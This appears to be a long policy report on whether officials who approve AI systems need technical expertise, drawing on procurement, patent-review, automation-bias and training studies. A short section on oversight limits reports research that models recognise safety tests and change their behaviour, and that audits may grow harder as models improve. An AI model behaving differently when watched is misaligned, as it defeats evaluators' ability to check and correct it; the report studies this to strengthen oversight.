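The description of the signer's job is accurate for most purchases, but not when the agency designs the system with the vendor. The imitation games are fair evidence that people can learn to judge work without doing it, at least when the judgement needs no calculation. Whether independent specialists are available depends on staffing, which varies widely between agencies.

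Most of the risk comes from the signer's decision about whether to call for help. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 systems are seriously flawed, and a specialist catches 80 percent of the flawed systems and wrongly stops 10 percent of the sound ones. The signer approves every system the specialist does not stop.

| Which files the signer refers | Files the specialist reads | Flawed systems approved | Share of approvals flawed |
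|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 90% of flawed systems, 30% of sound ones | 360 | 28 | 3.1% |
| Half, at random | 500 | 60 | 6.6% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |

A signer who is good at noticing trouble gets most of the benefit of a full review with about a third of the specialist time. A signer who cannot tell which files look suspicious uses more specialist time and approves twice as many flawed systems. An agency with weak signers should therefore require a specialist to review every high-risk file.

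Collins and Evans give a reason for an agency not to let specialists decide everything. Specialists have to act on incomplete evidence, so they tend to gloss over the uncertainty. When a mistake could harm the public, an outsider who understands the subject can draw attention to that uncertainty. The specialists may then describe the risk differently to whoever makes the decision, even if they don't change their minds about the facts.

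### When the specialists cannot tell either

The arrangement also assumes that somebody can find the flaw. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that AI governance depends on interactional expertise, which "starts to run out" as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Rost compares six ways of governing technology, from the rules on risk scores in US courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers. The risk scores are opaque because a company keeps a simple statistical model secret. If it had to disclose the model, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it.

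Disclosure does not remove two other kinds of opacity. Adversarial opacity arises when a model detects that someone is testing it and changes its behaviour. Rost cites research in which models recognised safety tests with close to 80 percent accuracy. Self-referential opacity arises when the developer designs the oversight, carries it out and interprets the results, so that no outsider can check.

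Adversarial opacity is the more serious problem for the informed signer, because specialists can't overcome it either. Self-referential opacity depends on who does the checking, and a law can change that by giving outsiders access and the power to refuse. Rost also notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. Rost was the only rater and offers the results of the comparison as hypotheses. The voluntary commitments combine the most capable models with the weakest institutions, so readers cannot tell from the sample which of the two causes the trouble.

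Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may also become harder to check as they improve. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines this risk for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests such models but has no regulatory powers. It draws on existing research, internal analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities. The report warns that audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident may all get harder. Approvers depend most on the audits, which come before the decision. The assessment is partly a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than a measured decline would be.

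Harder audits would be particularly bad for approvers without technical training. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so an official can follow at least some of it. One alternative, analysing a model's internal activity, takes contributory expertise even to attempt. If written reasoning became less informative, officials would have to take more on trust from a small number of specialists.

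Specialists may also become less able to check AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. As AI does more of the research, human researchers could lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them find errors. But AI tools could make checking easier or better, and Chan and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger.

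For now, the opacity objection applies mainly to frontier models with broad abilities. An agency can count how often the helpline software gets a caller's name wrong without knowing how the model works.

### Designing an approval that needs less expertise

An approver who must decide once, before anyone has used a system, has to predict how it will behave. An approver who can spread the decision over time can observe some of that behavior instead of predicting it. Suppose a state lets a company's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

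Each stage needs different knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over many cases and changes the system. The first 100 patients get real-time oversight, which requires knowledge of acne treatment but not of machine learning. Once the physician reviews decisions only afterwards, the patient may already have the medicine, so the checks mainly protect later patients. The weekly sample is useful only if someone has the statistical skill to tell whether a bad week is due to chance or to a fault in the system.

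State officials still have to decide how long each stage should last. If the physician finds no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients with none, the upper limit falls to 0.6 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, the first 100 patients would include no harmful prescriptions 37 percent of the time, and a weekly sample of 20 would contain at least one in only 18 percent of weeks. These figures assume the physician recognises every harmful prescription. A physician who starts approving prescriptions out of habit would make the system look safer than it is.

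Staged approval alone does not address changes that vendors make to a model after its approval. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration addresses this problem with a plan in which the manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make and which will trigger a new review. Rost considers this the most transferable idea in the comparison. Writing such a plan takes contributory expertise, but the officials who enforce it mostly need to determine whether a change falls within the agreed limits.

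Acne cream suits this approach because mistakes are usually mild and a doctor can correct them. Five hundred good outcomes provide very little evidence about a disaster that happens once in 100,000 uses. They are also weak evidence about a model that behaves well only while someone is checking every decision. An approver also cannot recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

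## Statistical studies of government buyers and reviewers

Economists have tried to measure whether an official's skill changes what a government gets, using records of real purchases and reviews. Imitation games cannot show this, though they can test whether an outsider recognises a good answer. The best of the economists' studies cover construction, services, standard supplies, military research and patents, where researchers can compare thousands or millions of past decisions.

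The main obstacle to measuring the effect of competence is that the most capable offices often get the hardest jobs. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, linked 122,533 US federal contracts to a survey in which employees rate the work of their own unit. The ratings were highest at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and lowest at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice. Yet the two low-rated departments stayed closer to their contracts' prices and dates. On an index where 1 means no overrun, Veterans Affairs scored 0.86 for cost and NASA scored 0.75. NASA buys things that are more likely to run late and over budget whoever is in charge, so a simple comparison would make competence look useless or even harmful.

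To get around this, researchers look for events that change an official's skill or available time for reasons unrelated to how hard the work is. They have used deaths, delayed retirements, promotions and changes of employer.

### What a good buyer is worth

Purchases are easiest to study when everyone knows what a good result is. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) covers 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. The buyers' job was to follow the rules and pay as little as possible. Officials often changed employers or bought for several bodies at once, so the average official worked with 5.2 organisations. If a hospital pays less for the same goods after a new official takes over, and that official's other employers also pay less, the official is probably the reason.

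By this method, officials and their organisations account for 39 percent of the variation in prices for near-identical items, in roughly equal shares. If the worst quarter of buyers performed as well as a buyer at the 75th percentile, Russia would spend about 12 percent less. The 39 percent estimate is well below the 60 percent that Best and colleagues reported in a 2018 version of the study.

The 39 percent covers everything that makes one buyer better than another, including skill, effort and honesty. Measures of corruption did not predict which buyers paid more. The buyers who paid less set lower maximum prices, and attracted and admitted more bidders. In 22 percent of auctions, officials approved only one supplier, who then got the contract at the maximum price. An agency buying AI can also end up with only one eligible supplier if it copies its requirements from one vendor's brochure.

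Best and colleagues also found that a rule's effect can depend on which officials apply it. Russia gave domestic goods a 15 percent advantage in some auctions, which saved 12 percent where the least effective quarter of officials applied it but only 0.7 percent where the most effective quarter did. The least effective officials had been attracting few bidders, and the advantage brought in local firms that would otherwise have stayed away. A purchasing rule that helps an inexperienced agency may therefore do little for an expert one.

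Services and construction are closer to AI than standard goods are, because the buyer has to work out what to ask for. Decarolis and colleagues measured delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations in service and construction contracts from 2010 to 2015. They measured competence by the average rating that staff in each of 96 bureaus gave to "the overall quality of work" in their unit. They used employee deaths as a source of variation, reasoning that a sudden death disrupts a bureau but is unrelated to how difficult its contracts are.

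The calculation has two steps. In years when a bureau lost at least one employee who was under 50 and earned $50,000 or more, its competence rating was 0.20 standard deviations lower, and its contracts did 0.05 standard deviations worse on cost. If the death harmed the contracts only by making the bureau less competent, the effect of one full standard deviation of competence is:

0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25 standard deviations of cost performance

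A different measure, based on any white-collar death in the state where the contractor did the work, gives 0.47, and using both measures gives 0.37. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in competence cuts days of delay by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent and renegotiations by half. Raising every bureau to the level of a NASA research centre, which ranks at the 90th percentile, would save about $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

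These large effects come from dividing one small number by another. A death is directly linked to a change of only 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations in a contract's cost, which is then divided by the change in competence ratings, also small. If a death harms contracts in some other way, for instance by leaving the remaining staff with more work each, the calculation wrongly attributes that harm to lost competence too. Decarolis and colleagues reply that the survey question is broad enough to capture everything a death could do to an office. But in that case "competence" includes having enough staff, and the estimate is less informative about expertise.

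There are two more reasons for caution. Large bureaus are more likely than small ones to lose someone in a given year, and the main regressions control for how much a bureau buys but not for how many people it employs. When Decarolis and colleagues compared each bureau only with itself over time, the effects were no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to ratings that barely change from year to year, and they found results similar to the main ones when they compared the start of the period with the end. The study is good evidence that well-run offices buy better, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

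### What happens when reviewers have less time

Patent examiners are the closest match to an AI approver in this research, since they accept or refuse technical submissions from people who know the technology better than they do. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 US examiners through more than a million applications. When an examiner is promoted, the Patent Office cuts the time for each application by 10 to 15 percent. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner doesn't start to receive better inventions.

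A shortage of time can lead examiners to grant patents they should refuse, because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give a reason for refusing, and finding a reason takes hours of searching through earlier inventions. The table shows how the hours allowed and the grant rates changed as the same examiners rose through the federal pay grades. The hours are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the fields allowed the most time, while the grant rates cover all fields.

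| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving the time patent examiners had to review an application raised the grant rate by 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time also searched less and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take the longest to prepare.

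A higher grant rate doesn't prove that reviews got worse, because the extra patents might have been good ones that a slower examiner would have refused by mistake. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the rules are similar and the offices spend more on each application. The patents an examiner granted after a promotion were less likely to succeed there. The study comes closest to measuring rubber-stamping, since the reviews became less accurate at separating good applications from bad ones. But the test is indirect and covers only inventions that someone thought worth protecting abroad, and the foreign offices make mistakes too.

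Suppose that an examiner with enough time would decide 1,000 applications without error and grant 600. With half the time, the same examiner would grant between 700 and 790, and 14 to 24 percent of those patents would be invalid.

The other changes that come with promotion do not explain the pattern well. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign more decisions without a colleague's review, which could make them more lenient, but grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when supervision stayed the same. Higher pay is not a good explanation either, because examiners also get raises while they stay in one grade, and their grant rates eventually fall during those years.

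Money may still explain why the office grants so many patents overall. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and the office relies on fees that it collects only if it grants the patent. This gives it a reason to approve applications even when its reviewers have the knowledge, time and authority to refuse them. Since the incentive applies at every grade, it cannot easily explain the jump at each promotion.

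The same researchers later estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Doubling would give senior examiners roughly the hours their junior colleagues already have, but it would give junior examiners far more time than anyone had in the 2017 data, and their extra hours might achieve less.

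The result should apply best to AI reviews in which approval is the default, such as those that give an official a fixed number of days to object. Where refusal is the default, a shortage of time should mostly cause delays, unless a deadline forces a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to such deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and they defended the finding in a reply. The timing of approvals was also not random, so the drugs approved just before a deadline may have been the difficult applications that took longest to review. For both reasons, this is weaker evidence than the patent study.

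### Overworked buyers

When government buyers are short of time, much of the harm occurs while they are writing the requirements. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2023), in *Bureaucratic Frictions and Innovation Procurement*, studied 1,970 research contracts that the US Air Force Research Laboratory awarded between 2005 and 2012. They counted a contract as successful if it led to a patent, and about 9 percent did. The laboratory's contracting officers have to turn a rather abstract idea into terms a company can work to, which is also much of the job when an agency buys AI.

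An office may be busy because its projects are difficult, so Giuffrida and Raiteri used retirements to estimate the effect of staffing. Managers know how many staff will become eligible to retire and hire replacements ahead of time. When more people stay than expected, the office has extra staff for reasons that have little to do with its projects. One additional officer, about 3 percent of the average office's staff, raised the chance that a contract would produce a patent by 2.5 percentage points, or 28 percent of the average rate.

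The estimate that 3 percent more staff produces 28 percent more successful contracts is hard to believe. The printed standard error implies that the true figure could be from about 0.4 to 4.7 points. The laboratory had only four contracting offices in the sample, so over eight years there were at most 32 staffing levels to compare. Without the retirement method, the estimated effect is close to zero. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, partly because other evidence agrees with it. Giuffrida and Raiteri cite earlier findings that busier agencies modified ordinary federal contracts more often and committed more money.

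They also offer some evidence of how overwork does harm. Busier officers gave companies less time to submit proposals. When the officer was overloaded, small and inexperienced contractors produced fewer patents, while large, experienced ones produced about as many as usual. This fits the idea that officers help by explaining what the government needs, and that established contractors can manage without this help. In AI purchasing, overloaded officials could therefore push agencies towards the largest vendors even if nobody intends it.

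Workloads can also rise quickly. Between 2000 and 2005, US federal purchasing grew by nearly 75 percent while the number of procurement staff stayed about the same. In February 2025, layoffs stopped all procurement at the Office of Personnel Management, according to press reports cited by Tillipman and Schooner in a commentary on the contracting workforce.

### Separating knowledge, time and cooperation

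The evidence that time matters is stronger than the evidence that knowledge matters, because most of these events change knowledge along with other things. A death takes away what the person knew, leaves more work for everyone else and may break up a team that worked well together. An officer who postpones retirement gives the office both an extra worker and decades of experience. A patent examiner's promotion separates time from knowledge better, since it mainly reduces the examiner's time and leaves their knowledge unchanged.

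None of these studies tested officials' knowledge of what they were buying or reviewing. The best indirect evidence on knowledge again comes from patents. After allowing for pay grade, Frakes and Wasserman found that an examiner's grant rate rose by about 7 points in the first few years and then declined. By the fourteenth year it was back where it began, about 8 points below its peak. They suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better cases for refusal, until a promotion leaves them too little time to use what they have learned. If so, a decade of learning lowers the grant rate by nearly as much as the loss of time between GS-7 and GS-14 raises it. But examiners could also become stricter with experience without becoming more accurate, and the figures come mostly from examiners who waited longer than usual for promotion.

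Experience of buying the same kind of thing seems to matter less. In the federal contracts, Decarolis and colleagues found no clear link between how many times a bureau had previously bought in a category and how well its contracts went. Experienced bureaus also did not rate their own work more highly. An agency that has bought many chatbots may not have learned how to judge the next one, especially if nobody checked how the earlier ones performed.

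*Buyers' role in innovation procurement* (Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2021) used managers' deaths to study US military research contracts. A 1 percent increase in the share of relevant officials who died reduced patents per contract by 32.3 percent, mainly because of deaths in the six months before the award. In the 2020 study of services and construction, Decarolis and colleagues likewise found that deaths did more harm while an office was designing a purchase than while the contractor was carrying it out. Good officials therefore seem to matter most when an office decides what to ask for and whom to choose. The timing does not show whether the harm comes from losing their knowledge or their working hours.

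Cooperation among colleagues may matter as much as a unit's ability to recruit skilled people or its practice of rewarding good work. The federal survey has separate questions on all three, and Decarolis and colleagues conclude from the answers that cooperation is the main reason competent bureaus get better results. *Buyers' role in innovation procurement* found that military research contracts also had worse outcomes where staff reported less cooperation. The claim is plausible, because a complex purchase needs technical, legal and financial staff to agree on one document. But in the 2020 study, Decarolis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use employee deaths to separate the effect of cooperation from that of skill, so this part of their evidence is only suggestive.

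If they are right, training individual officials will achieve less than its supporters hope. In an AI purchase, the analyst who spots that the test data is too easy has to persuade the contracting officer to write a better test into the contract. Decarolis and colleagues propose certifying whole purchasing offices as well as individual contracting officers. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly expects the licensed company, and not just its best engineer, to be an intelligent customer. The Russian result is consistent with this approach, since organisations there mattered about as much as the individuals who bought for them.

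### How far the results apply to AI

The official should matter more when requirements are vague. Decarolis and colleagues found that competence had larger effects in bureaus that award more complex contracts and in purchases where the buyer has more discretion. A review of research on government purchases of innovation, summarised in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Can public procurement drive innovation*, also describes buyers' expertise as crucial and lists poor training among the main barriers. The Russian estimates are less useful for judging the size of the effect in AI purchases, because two agencies rarely buy the same AI system for the same use and a low price is weak evidence of whether a system works.

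The outcomes in these studies are a bigger problem, because they don't measure how well a system works. A fraud model that flags nobody would count as a success in the federal data if it arrived on time, within budget and without renegotiation. A patent shows that a research contract produced something new, but not that the result is safe or useful. Officials who are good at keeping contracts on schedule may be no better than others at noticing a flawed model, and the purchasing studies don't test whether they are.

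Some of these measures are misleading for products that change after purchase. Decarolis and colleagues treat renegotiation as a bad outcome, which is reasonable for a building whose plans were complete at the start. With an AI system, an agency may amend the contract because its quarterly test found a fault, and an agency that never amends anything may not be testing. Giuffrida and Raiteri count it as a good sign when a contractor wins further research work without competition. It often is for a research laboratory, but an agency might renew an AI contract without competition only because it can no longer switch vendors.

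The lesson that the months before the award matter most also applies less well to products that change after purchase. It comes from contracts in which the buyer settles most of the important questions at the start. With an AI service, some of those questions come up again each time the vendor replaces the model. An agency that moved all its technical staff to the next purchase after signing would have nobody to answer them.

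The patent result should apply to AI review better than the others because it concerns the review process. Reading test reports and looking for gaps takes time in any field, and a reviewer who runs out of time has to fall back on the default decision. The main difference is that a patent application describes a fixed invention, and an examiner with enough time can find much of the evidence against it in public records. More time would do little to help a reviewer find flaws in an AI system if the file contains no evidence of them.

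A government could measure the effect for AI directly. It would assign AI systems to reviewers at random, give some reviewers twice as long as others, and have a separate team examine a sample of the decisions without knowing which group had made them. The same design could compare reviewers with and without technical training, to test the effect of knowledge separately from that of time. To detect a fall in the approval rate from 80 to 70 percent, the trial would need about 290 reviews in each group, at the usual standards of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. An agency that reviews 20 systems a year would take 29 years to complete all 580 reviews, so several agencies would have to pool their reviews and agree on what counts as a flaw.

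## Experiments and surveys with officials

Purchasing and patent records rarely isolate what an official knows. In an experiment, a researcher can give everyone the same task, vary the advice and count how often people accept a wrong answer. But in most experiments on AI advice, people judge one recommendation at a time, which is simpler than approving a whole system. In several, the participants were also members of the general public, and the AI tools predate current models.

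### Following advice that is wrong

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. Two involved members of the public, and one involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

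The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Members of the public were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that they were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm when wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud.

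These results suggest that Dutch officials do not defer to machines more than to people, but they don't show that officials can recognise bad advice. An official who believed every report, whether a person or a machine wrote it, would show no automation bias in this design.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who are future army officers rather than serving officials. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task three years earlier.

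In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates a rate of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. They counted people as following the AI only if they changed their answer, and they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would therefore count as rejecting correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, there should be roughly 524 trials with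 AI advice, which is close to the 516 the study counts.

The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but that may not explain why they made fewer errors. Within each group, people with more AI background were not less likely to follow wrong advice by a statistically significant margin. The difference in errors could come from military training in general or from the kind of person who gets into West Point. Kahn and colleagues think that training helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

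The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The public barely reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, they set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. An approver who relies on a vendor's assurance of extensive testing without seeing the tests similarly risks trusting a description that does not reflect the system's accuracy.

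### Whether a little knowledge is worse than none

The public sample came from a larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which about 9,000 people in nine countries did the aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, and that this rate rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent at the highest score. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

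If the same were true of approvers, a short course could make them worse at their job. But the evidence for the fall is weaker than it appears. The 16 percent is the fitted curve's value at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where the published coefficients give about 19 percent. Very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

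The study also does not establish how much knowledge counts as "a little". The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, while the raw rates peak near the average score of 0.22, so a training department could not tell whether its course would take officials up to the peak or past it.

Changing an answer sometimes corrected an error, because the AI was sometimes right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This is better evidence for the value of AI knowledge than the curve is, because it measures accuracy.

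Participants in both aircraft experiments saw a short scripted recommendation rather than output from a working AI model. Current models can give fluent reasons for their answers, and they are right more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people over-relied on automation more when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that applies to today's models, the older experiments probably understate how often an official would miss a rare mistake.

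### Whose expertise legislators listen to

Officials can only use technical advice if they pay attention to it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes a field experiment in which a think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received expert information, some a story, and some only background on the think tank. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better.

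Engagement in this study meant clicking on links and signing up for or attending a webinar. It could have come from an aide rather than the legislator, and a click does not show that anyone understood the material. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* dates the study to late 2021, which was before ChatGPT. Encouragingly, offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, so legislators with the most to learn may be willing to look at the evidence.

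Who provides the information also matters. In four experiments in two US state legislatures, the same expertise affected legislators' positions when it came from a legislative staffer but had no detectable effect when it came from lobbyists. The experiments were not about AI, and legislators seldom approve individual systems. Still, the results suggest that officials discount information from people with something to sell. This protects them from misleading vendors, but an honest vendor's warning may also have little effect unless someone inside government repeats it.

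### What training trials measured

The most relevant trial of AI training tested the UK's Digital Excellence Programme, an online course for senior civil servants with a module on "AI confidence". Barnard, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *LMEP-funded Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Evaluation*. The people they interviewed wanted senior officials to be able to "ask the right questions" and challenge their departments' projects, which is close to what an approver does.

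The Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial* gives results from a survey in which participants rated their own attitudes, behaviour and intentions. On the AI questions, the trained group scored 51.6 and the control group 48.2. The trial did not test whether either group could spot the flaw in a flawed proposal.

Even the gain in confidence is uncertain. Of the 158 people who signed up, 43 did not answer the final survey, leaving 47 in the trained group and 68 in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, about 40 percent of the trained group did not answer, compared with 14 percent of the control group. People who disliked the course may have been less likely to reply, which would make it look more effective than it was. Nearly all the participants had recently graduated from a fast-track scheme or were on accelerated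 development schemes, so they may have been keener to learn than most senior officials.

The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation of the Digital Excellence Programme for senior leaders* (2025) acknowledges that the results of its randomised trial are "not definitive". But ICF, the company that ran the trial, says in *Helping the UK Civil Service with impact and evaluation insights* that it was the first of any UK Civil Service training course. It shows that government can run such trials, and a later one could replace the survey with a test.

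Other British evaluations have the same gap. Digital Government Hub's *Unlocking Digital Excellence* (2025) describes a pilot for more than 50 senior local government managers that reported satisfaction, learning gains and changes in mindset. Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* (2025) covers a three-month trial of AI tools with more than 20,000 civil servants. The main result it reports is a saving of 26 minutes a day, which does not show whether users noticed the tools' mistakes.

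*Civil servants need AI confidence not just coding skills say government leaders* (Horton, 2026) reports on a panel where a Home Office official argued that departments should begin with confidence and judgement rather than software training. But training can raise officials' confidence without improving their judgement, and those officials will refer fewer files to specialists.

The best evidence that training changes what officials do comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received an AI legal assistant and training on how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course. They also used it more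 to improve or summarise text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is harder to check.

Choosing tasks whose results one can check is a useful skill, and a general course did less to teach it than tailored training. Courts with more exposure to judges who had both the assistant and tailored training also resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether judges noticed when the assistant was wrong. Appeals are a poor substitute for such a test because a litigant has to suspect an error and be willing to pursue it.

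### Why surveys of skill say little about catching flaws

Surveys find that governments are short of AI skills. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 UK government bodies in autumn 2023, and about 70 percent described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Von Knebel writes that most public-sector professionals cite a lack of skills as an obstacle, and that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. But a body that reports this barrier may mainly need engineers to install AI, so the answers do not show how many bodies could recognise a system they ought to refuse.

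The chief executive of Apolitical, the company that delivered the Digital Excellence Programme, told a conference in May 2025 that only 17 percent of the government leaders it had spoken to planned to improve their AI skills (Prakash, 2025, *'That's a disaster'*). Prakash does not say how many leaders Apolitical asked or how it chose them, and the company sells AI training. Plans are also a poor guide to what officials will learn. Barnard and colleagues report that by August 2024, 1,081 people had enrolled on the Digital Excellence Programme, 470 had started it and 240 had finished. Some interviewees blamed busy workloads.

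Officials' ratings of their own skill can be unreliable because they often need the same knowledge to catch a flaw as to realise that they would have missed it. Someone who has never heard that test questions can leak into training data will not mark themselves down for failing to look for leaks. A good course might even lower officials' ratings of themselves by teaching them how many ways a test can go wrong.

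The aircraft experiment hints at how far self-reports and tests can diverge in predicting whether people follow AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice rose from 19 percent at the lowest level of self-reported familiarity with AI to 22 percent at the highest, with a peak of 29 percent in between. The rate fell from 22 percent at the lowest knowledge quiz scores to 16 percent at the highest, though few people scored highly.

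Assigning training by self-rating can also send it to the wrong people. One UK department surveyed its senior officials and told those who rated themselves five out of five on certain criteria that they did not need the Digital Excellence Programme. Some of them presumably didn't, but the rule also excused overconfident officials, who are the most likely to approve a flawed system without asking for help.

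### An experiment with planted flaws

None of this research measures how much training an official needs before their approval is informative. An experiment could measure this by asking officials with different levels of training to review realistic submissions, some with planted flaws.

The researchers would write two versions of each submission, identical except that one contains a flaw. For example, both versions of a submission on benefits software might report the same accuracy, but in one the vendor tested the model on claims it had used for training. Other flawed submissions might leave out results for one group of claimants, or draw a conclusion from too few cases. Each reviewer would see one version of each submission and approve it, refuse it or ask for specific evidence. Reviewers would also give their reasons, so that the researchers would not count a refusal based on price as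 finding the flaw.

Everyone would have enough time, and the researchers would treat every refusal as final, so that differences between groups reflect knowledge rather than deadlines or the risk of being overruled. The groups could be officials with no AI training, officials who had taken a short course, officials who had spent months working alongside evaluators to gain interactional expertise, and specialists who can build the tests themselves. The researchers should assign the short course at random, and the longer placement too if enough officials volunteer. They can't randomly assign people to become specialists, so the specialists' results would partly reflect who chooses that career.

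The main result for each group would be a pair of numbers: how often it approves flawed systems and how often it approves sound ones. An agency could then set a standard. Suppose it expects 10 percent of submissions to be seriously flawed and wants flaws in no more than 5 percent of the systems it approves. By the earlier formula, the chance that a flawed system gets approval, divided by the chance that a sound one does, must be no higher than:

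(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 0.47

The table shows invented results that would point to a threshold.

| Reviewers | Flawed systems approved | Sound systems approved | Ratio | Share of approvals flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI training | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 9.5% |
| Two-day course | 70% | 85% | 0.82 | 8.4% |
| Six months alongside evaluators | 35% | 88% | 0.40 | 4.2% |
| Specialists | 25% | 90% | 0.28 | 3.0% |

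Here the threshold lies between two days and six months, and a second round with groups in that range could narrow it. The two-day course makes officials stricter with both flawed and sound systems, so it improves their approvals only slightly. A survey after the course might still show a large rise in confidence.

If the ratio instead fell steadily with training, there would be no natural threshold, so each agency would have to decide how much training to pay for. If officials with a short course did worse than those with none, that would support the warning from the aircraft experiment that a little knowledge can do harm. If even specialists approved most of the flawed systems, the files probably lacked the evidence that reviewers needed. The researchers could check this by letting half of each group run the model.

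The experiment need not be very large. Detecting a fall from 70 to 55 percent in approvals of flawed systems, at the usual statistical standards, would take about 163 independent decisions on flawed files per group. If each person reviewed six flawed and six sound files, and each person's decisions were moderately correlated with one another, about 55 reviewers per group would be enough, or 220 in all. That is about twice as many people as the analysis of the Digital Excellence Programme trial included.

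Two features of the design could make officials look better at finding flaws than they are. Half of the files contain flaws, so reviewers may be more suspicious than they are at work, where flaws are rarer. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding more files without flaws, though reviewing would take longer. Researchers can also only plant flaws they already understand, so officials who pass might still miss new ones. Because officials may now use AI to read long submissions, researchers should also give some reviewers an AI-written summary that leaves out the flaw and see whether they check the original file.

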